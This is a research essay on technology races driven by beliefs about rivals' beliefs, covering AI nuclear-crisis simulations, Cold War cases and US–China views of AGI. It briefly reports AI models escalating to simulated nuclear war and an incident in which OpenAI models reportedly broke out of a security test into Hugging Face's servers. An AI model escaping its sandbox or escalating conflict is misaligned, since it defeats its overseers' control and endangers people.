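In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three AI models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, the models wrote an assessment of their opponent and forecast its next move before choosing their own. Payne could then compare the forecasts with what the opponent did, using an escalation scale that ran up to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war.

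Gemini overestimated its opponents' aggression by an average of 55 points, an error that could feed a spiral. GPT-5.2 underestimated it by 43 points, and Claude's forecasts were almost unbiased. Claude often went further than it had announced, and GPT-5.2 wrongly attributed this to poor self-control, although Claude's own notes described it as deliberate. Payne calls GPT-5.2's mistake projection, because it assumed that its opponent valued consistency as it did.

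Some of the most damaging errors came from fearing the rival too little. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline but became much more aggressive when it faced defeat by a fixed date. In one game with a deadline, it held back for 18 turns and failed to carry out several threats. Gemini expected a conventional attack on the next turn, but GPT-5.2 ordered a large nuclear one, which the simulation's random accident rule turned into all-out war. Payne cannot fully separate the effect of deadlines from that of the scenarios, because each scenario was run either only with a deadline or only without one.

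Accidents also hid the players' intentions. In 86% of the games, at least one move turned out more aggressive than the player had chosen. Only that player knew it was an accident, so the opponent could not tell it from a deliberate escalation, much like the government in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model that mistakes restraint for racing.

These were 21 games among three models, with no lives or elections at stake, and the instructions described one of the leaders as unpredictable. The models' training text presumably included a good deal of Schelling and Jervis, so when their reasoning resembles those theories, it may be imitating them. Imitation less easily explains why a player could write a detailed, often perceptive analysis of its opponent, even identify the danger, and still forecast the wrong move.

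## Have states raced before because of what they thought a rival believed?

Since 1939, governments have several times misjudged what a rival expected from a new technology, and some spent heavily as a result. Historians know enough about five cases to examine what one side thought the other expected, whether it was right, whether that belief changed its spending or plans, and whether the effort stopped once the truth came out.

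| Case | What one side thought the other expected | Was it right? | Did it change plans? | Did the effort stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1939–45 | Germany expected a bomb in time for the war | No | Yes | No |
| Buran shuttle, 1976–92 | The United States expected a military payoff from its shuttle | Partly | Yes | Not for 16 years |
| Psychic research, 1950s–1995 | The rival expected usable powers | Partly | Yes, on a small scale | Slowly |
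| Missile gap, 1957–61 | The Soviet Union wanted a large missile force by about 1961 | No | Yes | No |
| Strategic Defense Initiative, 1983–89 | The United States expected a missile shield, and perhaps space weapons that could hit the ground | Partly | Briefly | Mostly, from 1987 |

### The German bomb

The Allies had reasons to fear a German atomic bomb. Scientists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the Nuclear Museum names Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi among the European physicists who worried about what Germany would do with it. According to HistoryNet, the Germans had begun uranium research two years before the Americans. They had also quickly rebuilt a damaged plant in Norway that produced heavy water, which some reactors need. OSTI's *Atomic Rivals and the ALSOS Mission* records that the leaders of the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme to build the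 bomb, firmly believed they were in a race.

All these signs also fitted a modest research programme, which is what Germany had. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, the Germans had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed, and they never built up an industrial effort. Their reasons are still disputed. *War on Heisenberg*, an essay in the London Review of Books, argues that German physicists wanted a reactor and that Werner Heisenberg, the most famous of them, thought a bomb was not feasible.

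Preston (2017) attributes the Allied effort to build an atomic bomb to uncertainty and fear of the worst case. Intelligence from Germany came in fragments, and the Allies filled the gaps by assuming the German government was trying to build one too. Houghton adds that the Americans thought the German project was well ahead of their own.

In November 1944, the Alsos Mission, a team that followed the Allied armies to investigate German science, found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no bomb and was far behind even in reactor research. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes a later passage in which Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, pointed out that this was eight months before the first American test. American work on the bomb continued anyway, and the United States dropped two bombs on Japan in August 1945.

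The war with Japan gave the project another purpose. Sunk costs would also have favored continuing, and because of them, new information about a rival can prevent a race much more easily than it can end one. In the running example, racing costs 30 and racing alone gains 10, so a conditional type that is sure its rival won't race never starts. But if it starts out of fear and has spent 25 by the time it learns that the rival isn't racing, finishing costs only 5 more and still gains 10, so it finishes.

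By the end of the war, the Alsos team was already working against the Soviet Union. It entered a German town the night before Soviet forces were due to occupy it and took away a good part of the world's radium. The bomb that the Allies had built out of fear of Germany gave the Soviet Union a good reason to build one too. After overestimating Germany's progress, American analysts underestimated the Soviet Union's. Houghton recounts that they put the earliest probable date for a Soviet bomb at 1953, which was almost four years too late.

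### A shuttle that made no economic sense

NASA promoted its space shuttle as a cheap way to reach orbit, but Soviet engineers did not believe the figures. In a 1995 interview quoted in The Space Review's *Target Moscow (part 2)*, Yuri Mozzhorin, who headed the leading Soviet space research institute, TsNIIMash, recalled that American rockets had been putting less than 150 tons a year into orbit. The shuttle was supposed to fly 60 times a year, carrying 1,770 tons up and 820 tons back. His institute's studies found that this would save nothing, so he concluded that the shuttle had a military goal. His researchers guessed that the Americans wanted to test laser and particle-beam weapons in orbit and bring them back for adjustment.

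The Space Review's *Target Moscow* describes a 1976 study of the same puzzle by two Soviet mathematicians, Dmitry Okhotsimsky and Yuri Sikharulidze. They calculated that an expendable rocket of similar size could carry about three times the shuttle's payload, and they saw no advantage to the shuttle except when it was flying through the atmosphere. They concluded that it was meant to dive towards Moscow, release a nuclear bomb and return to California after a single orbit. Part of their evidence was a mistranslation that called the US Defense Department the main future user of the shuttle, rather than an important one. They never explained how the crew would drop a bomb from a spacecraft whose cargo doors were on top and could not open during re-entry.

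This study could not have led to Buran, the Soviet shuttle, though veterans of the Soviet programme have often said it did. The government approved Buran on 17 February 1976, nine days before the mathematicians' institute printed the first version of the study. The institute's director signed it on 24 March. Day's *Nuking Moscow with a Space Shuttle* notes that the historian Bart Hendrickx pointed out the problem in 2007.

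The decree that approved Buran is better evidence of what Soviet leaders thought. Its first stated objective was to counteract the "likely adversary" in the military use of space. It also specified a payload of 30 tons to orbit and 20 tons back, close to that of the American shuttle. In June 1974, TsNIIMash and five other institutes had concluded that such a system made little economic sense for the Soviet Union. So Soviet leaders approved Buran despite their own experts' assessment, largely because they thought the Americans saw a military use for the shuttle.

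They were partly right. The US Air Force did plan to launch military satellites on the shuttle, and had demanded that it be able to return to base after one orbit. But the shuttle was mainly a civilian project, and the Americans weren't using the promised savings to hide a military purpose. According to The Space Review, they were "lying to themselves" about the savings.

Soviet experts disagreed about the shuttle's hidden purpose. Their theories included bombing, beam weapons and, as a Smithsonian curator told National Geographic, capturing or destroying satellites. A government can evidently act on the belief that its rival has seen something valuable without knowing what it is.

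The American shuttle began flying in 1981 but never flew from the California base that had alarmed Soviet analysts. The Soviet programme continued anyway. Buran made one short uncrewed flight in November 1988, and the project ended only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Sikharulidze still defended his conclusions in a memoir published in 2017.

The evidence for Soviet motives is weaker than this story suggests. Nobody knows whether TsNIIMash made its cost studies before or after the decision, and nearly everything else comes from memoirs and from histories by organisations that worked on Buran.

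### Psychic powers

Research on telepathy and moving objects by thought is the closest thing to a race for a prize that did not exist. *Paranormal Phenomena* (Van Dyke and Juncosa, 1973), a RAND briefing for the Pentagon's research agency, traced the revival of Soviet research to a false report. Soviet telepathy research began in the 1920s and lapsed in 1939. It resumed in the late 1950s after two French magazines described successful telepathy experiments between the shore and the American submarine *Nautilus*.

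The US government denied the story, and in 1963 an American magazine exposed it as a fabrication. The Soviet press printed extracts from the exposé, but the number of Soviet publications on the subject kept rising until the mid-1960s. American visitors still faced questions about the *Nautilus* in the early 1970s.

By then, Soviet work was influencing the United States too. According to a declassified CIA article, the researcher Russell Targ met the agency's analysts in April 1972 and told them about Soviet experiments. The analysts obtained films of Soviet subjects apparently moving objects with their minds, and tests at the Stanford Research Institute followed. US agencies kept funding such work until 1995, spending more than $20 million in total. May, a longtime participant, attributes the work to Cold War necessity in *Star Gate*.

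Some of the fear rested on figures that failed a simple check. Western visitors had reported Soviet budgets of 12 to 20 million rubles a year. That would pay for four to seven thousand people, or two to three hundred at each of the 20 research centres visitors had mentioned, by Van Dyke and Juncosa's calculation, and nobody had seen anything close to that. Van Dyke and Juncosa judged that the visible efforts of the two countries were about equal, and that most Soviet researchers worked unpaid in their spare time.

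Tart's *A Survey of Expert Opinion on Potentially Negative Uses of Psi* describes parapsychologists' concern that the Soviet Union was secretly funding military psychic research at a high level. MuckRock's *CIA feared a widening "psychic gap" with the Soviets* reports the same worry in declassified files, and The Washington Post (1988) cited defectors who said Soviet psychics could kill by telepathy.

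But fear of the rival was never the only motive. Kress, a CIA officer, argued for a new programme because he thought the experiments had already produced enough evidence that psychic powers were real. Some Soviet researchers also believed in the powers, but in 1968 Soviet officials campaigned to discredit the subject because they feared it would encourage religion.

The American programme was also cheap, costing less than $1 million a year on average, which May calls almost a rounding error by military standards. When racing costs little, fear of a rival can more easily push a sceptical government into it. If G, the gain from racing alone, were 0, the loss from being left behind were 20 and racing cost only 1, a government would need to be 95% sure of its rival's restraint before holding back. Psychic research therefore shows that two largely sceptical governments can keep each other's programmes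 going, but it is weak evidence that they would do so for something as expensive as an AGI race.

### The missile gap

Between 1957 and 1961, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was building intercontinental missiles much faster than the United States. Their mistake was mainly about what the Soviet Union had. Neither side doubted that the missiles worked or were worth having, so the case differs from the three before it.

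The intelligence officer Howard Stoertz listed the estimates in a 1968 paper, preserved in the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970). In December 1957 analysts thought the Soviet Union could have 500 operational missiles sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. In February 1960 they expected 140 to 200 launchers by mid-1961. In September 1961 they cut the figure to between 10 and 25, and they later lowered it again.

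The analysts erred partly because they assumed that Soviet leaders highly valued these missiles and would steadily build a large force of them. They later concluded that in 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few of the cumbersome first model and wait for the next. Because Soviet secrecy was so tight, the analysts did not treat the lack of evidence for missile sites as evidence that there were none. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting. British analysts used much the same raw intelligence but made more accurate estimates of these missiles because they started from different assumptions.

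The size of the threat also made it harder to admit ignorance. In a draft briefing of February 1961, Sherman Kent, a senior CIA official, wrote that the evidence on missile deployment was so poor that analysts would rather give no numbers. They gave numbers anyway because the missile was "the single unanswerable threat to US security".

Bird and Bird report in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* that the Soviet successes of 1957 led the United States to start or speed up about a dozen strategic attack programmes at once. Satellite photographs then narrowed the uncertainty, and Day's *Of myths and missiles* says that definitive proof that Siberia held no hidden missile force came in late 1961. The missile gap had favoured the United States. Bird and Bird think the new estimate gave defence purchasing a more rational basis in 1962 and 1963, but the build-up continued, and by 1967 the United States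 had deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) argues that the scare helped set patterns in the arms race that lasted throughout the Cold War.

### A rival that mostly declined to follow

In March 1983 President Reagan announced a plan to defend the United States against nuclear missiles, partly with weapons in space. The plan became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or Star Wars. Soviet scientists soon concluded that it would be expensive, difficult and easy to circumvent. A commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov thought even prototypes of the plan's beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000.

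Westwick (2008), in *The strategic offense initiative?*, asks why the Soviet leadership did not let the Americans waste their money. Part of his answer is that Soviet officials feared missile-defense lasers could be used to attack. A laser that could destroy a rising missile might also hit targets on the ground, with almost no warning. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wrote to Reagan in June 1985 that neither side could rely on the other's assurances about its intentions. American scientists advising the State Department agreed that such attacks were possible. They saw little use for them because nuclear weapons would be more effective, but they had no assurance that Soviet planners would see it the same way.

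The Soviet defence industry is the other part of the answer. Podvig, in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, reconstructed the Soviet response to SDI from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, an adviser on defence industry to the Communist Party leadership. In July 1985, under pressure from the ministries that built weapons, the government approved two large programmes to match SDI, one for ground-based defences and one for weapons in space. Most of the projects in them already existed. The space programme included almost every Soviet launcher and satellite under development, which gave Buran, the Soviet shuttle, a new justification nine years after its approval.

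The attempt to match SDI did not last long. In March 1986 Gorbachev asked his advisers whether they should be so afraid of it. That October, after a summit with Reagan in Reykjavik, the Soviet leadership asked for ways to defeat a missile shield. By July 1987 the ministries had proposed cheaper measures, such as missiles that spun or burned out faster to make lasers less effective, and weapons to destroy the shield's satellites. Work on the main Soviet space laser had stopped by September, four months after its test craft failed to reach orbit. Later that year, when Reagan said he meant to deploy SDI, Gorbachev replied that he thought it was a waste of money and would not work.

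Podvig and Westwick disagree about how complete the change was. Podvig finds no sign that the space programme's beam-weapon projects continued after 1987, and thinks the whole response added little to Soviet military spending. Westwick points to an X-ray laser test late that year and to Soviet diplomatic opposition that lasted until 1989. But both describe a government that doubted its rival's technology and stopped well short of copying it.

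The two-action game leaves out what the Soviet Union did, because countermeasures are neither racing nor simply holding back. In the running example, suppose a government could spend 10 on countermeasures that cut its loss from being left behind from 60 to 15. If the rival raced, the government would lose 25 with countermeasures, compared with 30 if it raced too. If the rival held back, the government would lose 10 with countermeasures, compared with 20 if it raced alone. Countermeasures would then be better than racing whatever the government believed about its rival. The Soviet Union could take this course because a missile shield has weak points that an opponent can attack cheaply, but it is much less clear that AGI would have any.

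### Races that did not happen

These five cases cannot show how often suspicion of a rival leads to a race, because races leave more evidence than decisions not to race. A government that considers a crash programme and decides against it may leave only a memorandum, and few people would write about rumours of foreign breakthroughs that led to nothing. Research on AI tends to draw on the same well-known history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that take lessons for AI from nuclear technology, where the weapon worked and the race took place.

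Germany in 1942 may be one of the missing cases, in which a state suspected a rival and still held back. It had scientists who could have suspected an Allied bomb project, but it kept its own research small. To count it as such a case, we would have to know what German leaders thought the Allies expected. Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, looked for studies of what the Axis powers knew and found almost nothing in print.

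The list is also biased towards mistakes. When a government fears a rival's programme and turns out to be right, historians call it foresight, and the role of the government's beliefs about the rival is easy to overlook.

Motives are hard to separate even where the archives are open. An official who wants money for a project has a reason to mention the rival, whether or not the rival convinced him. During the missile gap, the US Air Force, which stood to gain from a larger missile force, often gave the highest estimates of Soviet missiles, while the Army often gave lower ones. Later recollections can also exaggerate the rival's role. Boris Gubanov's memoirs are a main source for the claim that the bombing study caused Buran, but he became the project's chief designer six years after it was approved.

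Whether a state stopped its effort when its fear proved false is an unreliable guide to its real motive. The Manhattan Project continued after the fear had gone, which could mean that the fear had never been essential or only that the bomb was nearly finished. The Soviet response to SDI shrank because Soviet leaders had become more confident that they could defeat the system cheaply and because arms control talks had given them another way to deal with it, not because they had discovered that Reagan doubted his own programme.

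### Which readings fit

Under reading (a), neither government expects much from the technology, but each suspects the other might. Psychic research fits this best. Most officials on both sides seem to have been sceptical, each side's interest helped justify the other's, and the original *Nautilus* report was false. The fit is imperfect because enthusiasts on both sides did expect results.

The Soviet space shuttle, Buran, is an example on the Soviet side only. Soviet experts doubted that a shuttle was worth building, but their government copied the American one because of what it thought the Americans expected from it. The Americans had not built theirs out of fear of a Soviet shuttle. The atomic bomb is a weaker example, because the Allies themselves expected a bomb to work. They were badly wrong in thinking that Germany, which doubted it, expected the same. In the case of the Strategic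 Defense Initiative (SDI), President Reagan really did believe in his programme, but the Soviet Union doubted it and mostly held back from racing.

None of the five fits reading (b), in which each government knows that the other doubts the technology but fears that the other misjudges it. There are traces of the reasoning it would require. When Mstislav Keldysh, the head of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, heard the theory about the shuttle bombing Moscow, he reportedly said that the Americans might really believe the Soviets could not work out the shuttle's purpose. Van Dyke and Juncosa warned that a real American psychic programme might increase Soviet funding. In 1978 William Perry, a senior Pentagon official, warned that shuttle launches over the Soviet Union could look like a missile attack.

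So officials do sometimes consider how a rival sees them. But Keldysh proposed a diplomatic protest, and the other two were urging caution. None of the three argued that his side should build something because the rival had misread it. If a government did race for that reason, proving it would take secret assessments from both capitals from the same period, and many of the Soviet ones are still closed.

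## What do Washington and Beijing believe about AGI and about each other's beliefs?

Nobody outside the two governments can yet check what each believes about the other's AGI plans against the other's actual plans, as historians can for American beliefs about Soviet missiles. Outsiders have to rely mostly on speeches, plans and budgets to work out four things: what American leaders expect, what Chinese leaders expect, what Americans think China expects, and what Chinese officials and analysts think the United States expects. Speeches are the weakest evidence, because an official may exaggerate a technology to win funding or play down a programme to reassure the rival. Plans and budgets are better, because they commit money and people. In both countries, the heads of AI companies talk about AGI far more confidently than governments do, and outsiders easily mistake the companies' views for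 the government's.

### What American leaders expect

American officials disagreed about AGI in 2025. Ben Buchanan, who had advised President Biden on AI, told the journalist Ezra Klein in March that systems fitting the term would quite likely arrive during President Trump's second term. In August David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, wrote that predictions of a rapid take-off to AGI had been wrong, because the leading models were staying close together in ability. He was doubting both the timing and the idea that any company could gain a decisive, lasting lead. Others talked about a race without explaining what they were racing toward. For example, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, noted in early 2025 that Interior Secretary Doug Burgum had warned of an "AI arms race".

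Many heads of the leading American AI companies expect AGI to come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human help. Qian reports in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in January 2026 that AI could do most or all of a software engineer's work within six to twelve months. OpenAI's Sam Altman was aiming to have AI build its own successor in 2028. If they are right, whoever starts this process first will keep pulling further ahead, which would make AGI a decisive prize. Qian thinks this theory has shaped how people in Washington talk about racing China.

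Companies also provide most of the money. Stargate, the $500 billion data-centre project that Trump announced at the White House in January 2025, is a private venture. It is good evidence that investors expect a great deal from AI, but much weaker evidence of what the president expects.

In early 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a strategy to make the US military "AI-first". He promised to win the race by building AI-first forces in every domain of warfare, according to a Chinese state television report, CCTV News's *A "Turning Point" for Chinese and American AI?* (2026). But the strategy concerns training, intelligence and combat systems, which a defence secretary could want even if he thought AGI was decades away.

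On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered the federal government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". According to CCTV News, his reason was that "artificial" suggests something fake and the technology is real. He was renaming technology that already existed, so the order is little evidence of whether he expects machines that outperform people at most cognitive work. On 20 November, the day after he met President Xi Jinping, he remarked that superintelligence "may be too super" and said the two leaders had agreed on some joint guardrails (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). That suggests some concern about how powerful the technology might become, though the remark was offhand and not a forecast.

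Disagreements within the administration are easier to see over control of AI than over timing. The Chinese commentator Zhou (2026) points to several in *From Technological Change to Global Governance*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was encouraging leading AI companies to consider putting about 5% of their shares into a vehicle the government would choose. Foreign media reported that the military had used generative AI to select targets in Iran, while the Pentagon labelled Anthropic, a leading US AI company, a supply-chain risk. The administration might want a stake in AI companies because it expects AGI to be a decisive prize that they could win, or simply because it thinks their shares will rise.

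### What Chinese leaders expect

In early 2025 there was fairly strong evidence that China's leaders doubted AGI, or at least were not planning for it. ChinaTalk staged a debate between two imaginary analysts and concluded that the sceptic had the better case about the government. The government's main AI policy was AI Plus, a programme to spread AI through factories, hospitals and public services. One ministry's funding round named AGI as a focus but paid for projects aiming at data centres with 1,024 AI chips, when American companies were building clusters of 100,000. The same ministry listed AGI next to the metaverse and humanoid robots. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition", and regulators had kept Baidu's chatbot from the general public for months while they finished their rules.

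The sceptic's case also depends on the translation of *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), which can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, meaning a system that does several tasks instead of one. The Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, used the term in the spring of 2023. A couple of months later, an article in People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, explained it as general-purpose AI and described the technology as being in its "early stages".

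The term returned in March 2026 in the 15th Five-Year Plan, in which the government promised to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". Qian argues that the modest translation no longer works, because the plan's next sentence treats general-purpose large models separately. This is a good argument about what the term means, but much weaker evidence of when Chinese planners expect AGI or whether they expect to gain anything decisive from it. The government promises only to explore, the plan's executive summary doesn't mention AGI, and the government's AI agenda for 2026 still prioritizes concrete deployment targets. Qian concludes that Beijing is "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested in AGI but not convinced that it is coming soon.

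Other official writing from 2026 mostly supports that verdict. In May, Yu, the head of a state research institute, wrote in *Qiushi*, the Party's main theory journal, that AI was moving from "passive training" to "self-evolution". This sounds like recursive self-improvement, but the evidence given in *Accurately Grasping the Frontiers and Competitive Landscape of AI* (Yu, 2026) is that top models now appear every few weeks instead of every few months and have grown much larger. Yu also wrote that extra investment was bringing smaller and smaller improvements in performance. *What We Need More as AI Grows Stronger* (2026), published in another Party journal, *Red Flag Manuscript*, called AI a new tool of production, not a second kind of mind. It argued that China should abandon the Western habit of simply piling up computing power and electricity.

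Such statements may not reflect private beliefs. The *Red Flag Manuscript* article justified its view with Marxist theory, which treats machines as instruments of human labour, and a Party author might repeat that however capable he privately expected AI to become. The advice to use less computing power also suits a country that cannot buy enough of the best chips.

In July 2026 Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI, like a fine horse, should run "both fast and steady". *Letting the Fine Horse of AI Run Fast and Steady* (2026), an official commentary in Qiushi, explained running fast in terms of home-grown technology, industry and practical uses such as inspection robots. Xi also called for AI to remain under human control at all times, which ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* took as a sign that technical safety had reached the top of the policy agenda.

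Chinese companies have gone further than the government in making AGI a goal. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had named AGI as the company's goal by early 2025, and Alibaba's chief executive had called it the ultimate goal. By November 2026, company leaders were talking about self-improving AI. *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reports that Tang Jie, a founder of Z.ai (Zhipu), called self-improvement a critical pathway to AGI. According to jacquesthibs, Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

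But Chinese scientists who expect AGI may not expect it soon. Many of those Qian quotes think that AI will reach human-level intelligence only by acting in the physical world through robots and learning from the results, which is much slower than having software rewrite software. Chinese executives also have commercial reasons to talk about AGI, and Z.ai's chief executive described his version of self-improvement shortly before the company went public. Still, these ideas are reaching the leadership. Zheng Nanning, a professor who thinks AGI must be able to act in and adapt to the physical world, briefed the Politburo in April 2025, and the list of research areas in the Five-Year Plan closely resembles what leading AI scientists had recommended.

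### The November article in Qiushi

On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi* published *How to Meet the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance* (Qing, 2026). Qing wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, an American specialist on Chinese AI policy, considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

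This passage is also hard to translate. Some Chinese readers understand *zhineng baofa* (智能爆发) as a looser "intelligence burst", which could mean only that AI is improving very fast. Others think the article may express the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. The passage is one sentence in a long article that also covers faked videos, attacks on power grids and the small share of AI that poor countries control. Qing gave no date and did not call for slower development.

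Even on the stronger reading, Qing was describing a danger rather than a benefit to be won. In the running example, a government that thinks AGI might destroy everyone should assign a higher cost (c) to racing, but it need not expect a larger gain from racing alone (G). The article therefore shows that a leading Party journal will publish discussion of very powerful AI as a real possibility, but not that China's government believes in AGI.

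Chinese officials seem more immediately worried about domestic threats. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on six main risks of AI, including a threat to the security of the political regime. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reported that China was at the same time dismissing American proposals to slow down. *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), an opinion column in The Straits Times, argued that Beijing was less afraid of rogue machines than of people using AI to tear society apart.

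### What Americans think China expects

American officials have usually described China as racing for AI in general. The USCC, a congressional commission, wrote in *U.S. China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (November 2024) that China was funding programmes "to dominate technologies of the future", including AI, quantum technology, biotechnology and batteries. This passage does not attribute a belief in AGI to China, since a country can hope to dominate batteries without expecting them to bring a decisive advantage. The same commission nevertheless proposed an American crash programme for AGI that year.

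American companies made bolder claims. ChinaTalk quotes OpenAI's statement that China was "determined to overtake us by 2030". Overtaking a competitor and reaching AGI are different aims, but someone who already expects AGI around 2030 will take them to mean the same thing.

Specialists who read Chinese documents tended to be more sceptical, and often found the emphasis on applications reassuring because it seemed to give the United States time. In December 2025 Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House earlier that year, said in an interview quoted by Qian that China did not strike him as "that AGI-pilled". He thanked God for that, but worried about what would happen if it changed, since a country that starts late has to pay more to catch up.

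By 2026 that reassurance had weakened. Qian warned that Western analysts were listening for words that Chinese researchers had no reason to use. In February MiniMax, which other Chinese companies regard as purely commercial, announced that AI was writing 80% of its new code, without calling this recursive self-improvement. A state-backed institute in Shanghai built a system that feeds its agents' experience directly back into training, and described it in the language of AI Plus. In November jacquesthibs reported the impression that Chinese companies now took AGI seriously, but not yet superintelligence.

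Others focus on what China can do rather than what it expects. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, calls advanced Chinese AI a "serious and growing threat". An official who accepted this could favour an American build-up without having any view on Chinese beliefs about AGI. Much of the American case for racing may rest on such ordinary fears of what the US would lose by falling behind.

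### What Chinese officials and analysts think America expects

The evidence is thinnest on what Beijing thinks Washington believes about AGI. It comes from state media, Party journals and a few academics, all writing for the public. These writers rarely ask when Washington expects AGI, and usually describe an American wish to remain dominant.

People's Daily (2026) published one of the more direct statements in an interview with the AI researcher Zeng Yi. The interviewer, Peng Fei, said that some developed countries had "the accelerator to the floor" on superintelligence. Zeng replied that humanity had to prevent an arms race, and that it would be better to go a little slower and lay firm foundations for safety. China Daily published an English version of the conversation in February as *Superintelligence development* (2026).

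Several later articles describe the United States as ambitious, careless or both. In July Zhong (2026), in *Who Takes the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?*, discussed an incident in which OpenAI models broke out of a security test and entered Hugging Face's servers. Zhong blamed an American policy that leaves AI to the market and pays little attention to safety. Zhong does not claim that Washington expects AGI, but a careless rival can be frightening because, as Tan argued, its AI might cause a disaster. In October Mei (2026), in *From "Artificial Intelligence" to "Superintelligence"*, treated Trump's renaming order as part of a wider effort to turn AI into a project of national strategic competition. The order may have been mostly about a word Trump disliked, but it gave a Chinese analyst reason to think he was serious about superintelligence.

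Chinese writers also mix up American companies and the American government. Zhou names the Treasury secretary as a promoter of Stargate and describes the project as an attempt to consolidate America's advantage, although private investors are paying for it. In September the Global Times reported that three Anthropic researchers feared out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade (translated in Cowhig (2026), *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*). Yicai Global's August commentary *How Far Are We From Artificial Superintelligence?* reported that the world's leading laboratories were turning from AGI towards superintelligence, though many obstacles remained. A Chinese reader could easily conclude from such reports that "America" expects superintelligence soon. Americans make the same mistake when they treat the ambitions of DeepSeek's founder as China's policy.

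China's reaction to the American calls for a slowdown suggests the opposite. Amodei had proposed that companies "pace the frontier", and Altman and Elon Musk agreed. If Chinese officials had believed them, they would have had to conclude that the heads of three leading American companies expected dangerously powerful AI soon. According to The Straits Times, China rejected what it saw as "fearmongering". Either the officials thought the danger was exaggerated, or they suspected that the Americans had another reason for wanting everyone to slow down.

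Chinese security officials also have reasons to worry about AI that are unrelated to AGI. In an April 2026 article summarised by Trivium China (2026), Chen Yixin cited the use of AI for intelligence, target recognition and combat in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran. He concluded that AI would have a tremendous impact on future warfare. A government that reaches this conclusion will fear falling behind in military AI even if it doesn't take Washington's talk of superintelligence seriously.

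There is also some evidence of third-order beliefs, meaning what Chinese analysts think Americans think of China. Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University, told a Chinese news site that the last three American administrations had all regarded China as their most important strategic competitor in AI. The introduction to the interview, Guancha's *What Difficulties Does China Face in Competing with America on AI?* (2026), describes American politicians and technologists as increasingly wary of Chinese models, even panicked. In the earlier example, this kind of knowledge forced government B to race. But the example would apply here only if China expected the panic to produce a race for AGI, and Cai was mainly talking about restrictions on Chinese companies.

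### Signals with innocent explanations

Each government can also look to the other's actions for evidence of its beliefs. The same few actions come up repeatedly, and a government might take any of them because it expects AGI or because it has more ordinary aims.

| What the rival sees | Why it suggests belief in AGI | An innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| American controls on chip exports | They cover almost everything China needs to train a leading model | Washington wants to slow China's military and protect its own industry |
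| American spending on data centres | Its scale seems to require a huge payoff | Companies expect to sell a lot of ordinary AI services |
| Chinese spending on chip-making | China wants the means to train the largest models itself | The export controls made foreign supply unreliable |
| Chinese model releases | Companies are closing the gap with the best American models | Cheap, capable models attract customers |

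Cai gives the clearest Chinese interpretation of the export controls. She says that during Trump's first term, the United States acted against particular companies, such as Huawei. Under Biden, it restricted advanced computing and chip-making equipment in 2022 and added high-bandwidth memory and more software tools in 2024. She concludes that the controls had come to target the whole process by which China builds frontier AI. Such controls would make sense if Washington expected AGI, but also if it expected almost any other valuable use of frontier AI. In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China in return for a share of the revenue. He is unlikely to have done so if he expected computing power to decide which country won a lasting advantage.

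The US controls also make it harder for Washington to read Chinese beliefs, because what China builds now reflects limits on its chip supply as well as what it wants to build. In ChinaTalk's debate, one side explains China's lack of giant data centres by a shortage of chips. The other answers that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024 but scattered them across small and often underused clusters, so it must have lacked conviction. The second argument is better, but companies that expect their supply to be cut off may also buy whatever chips they can and work out how to use them later.

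Spending is a better signal when we know who is paying and for what. In early 2025 the Bank of China announced support worth about $28 billion a year for AI, but also for robots, new materials and biomanufacturing. Stargate intended to spend $100 billion a year. Alibaba planned to spend about $17.5 billion a year, while Amazon spent $77.8 billion in 2024. These figures support the view that China was not racing then, though a poorer or more efficient competitor could race with less. A $47 billion state fund for chip-making is even harder to interpret, since cars, phones and missiles need chips too.

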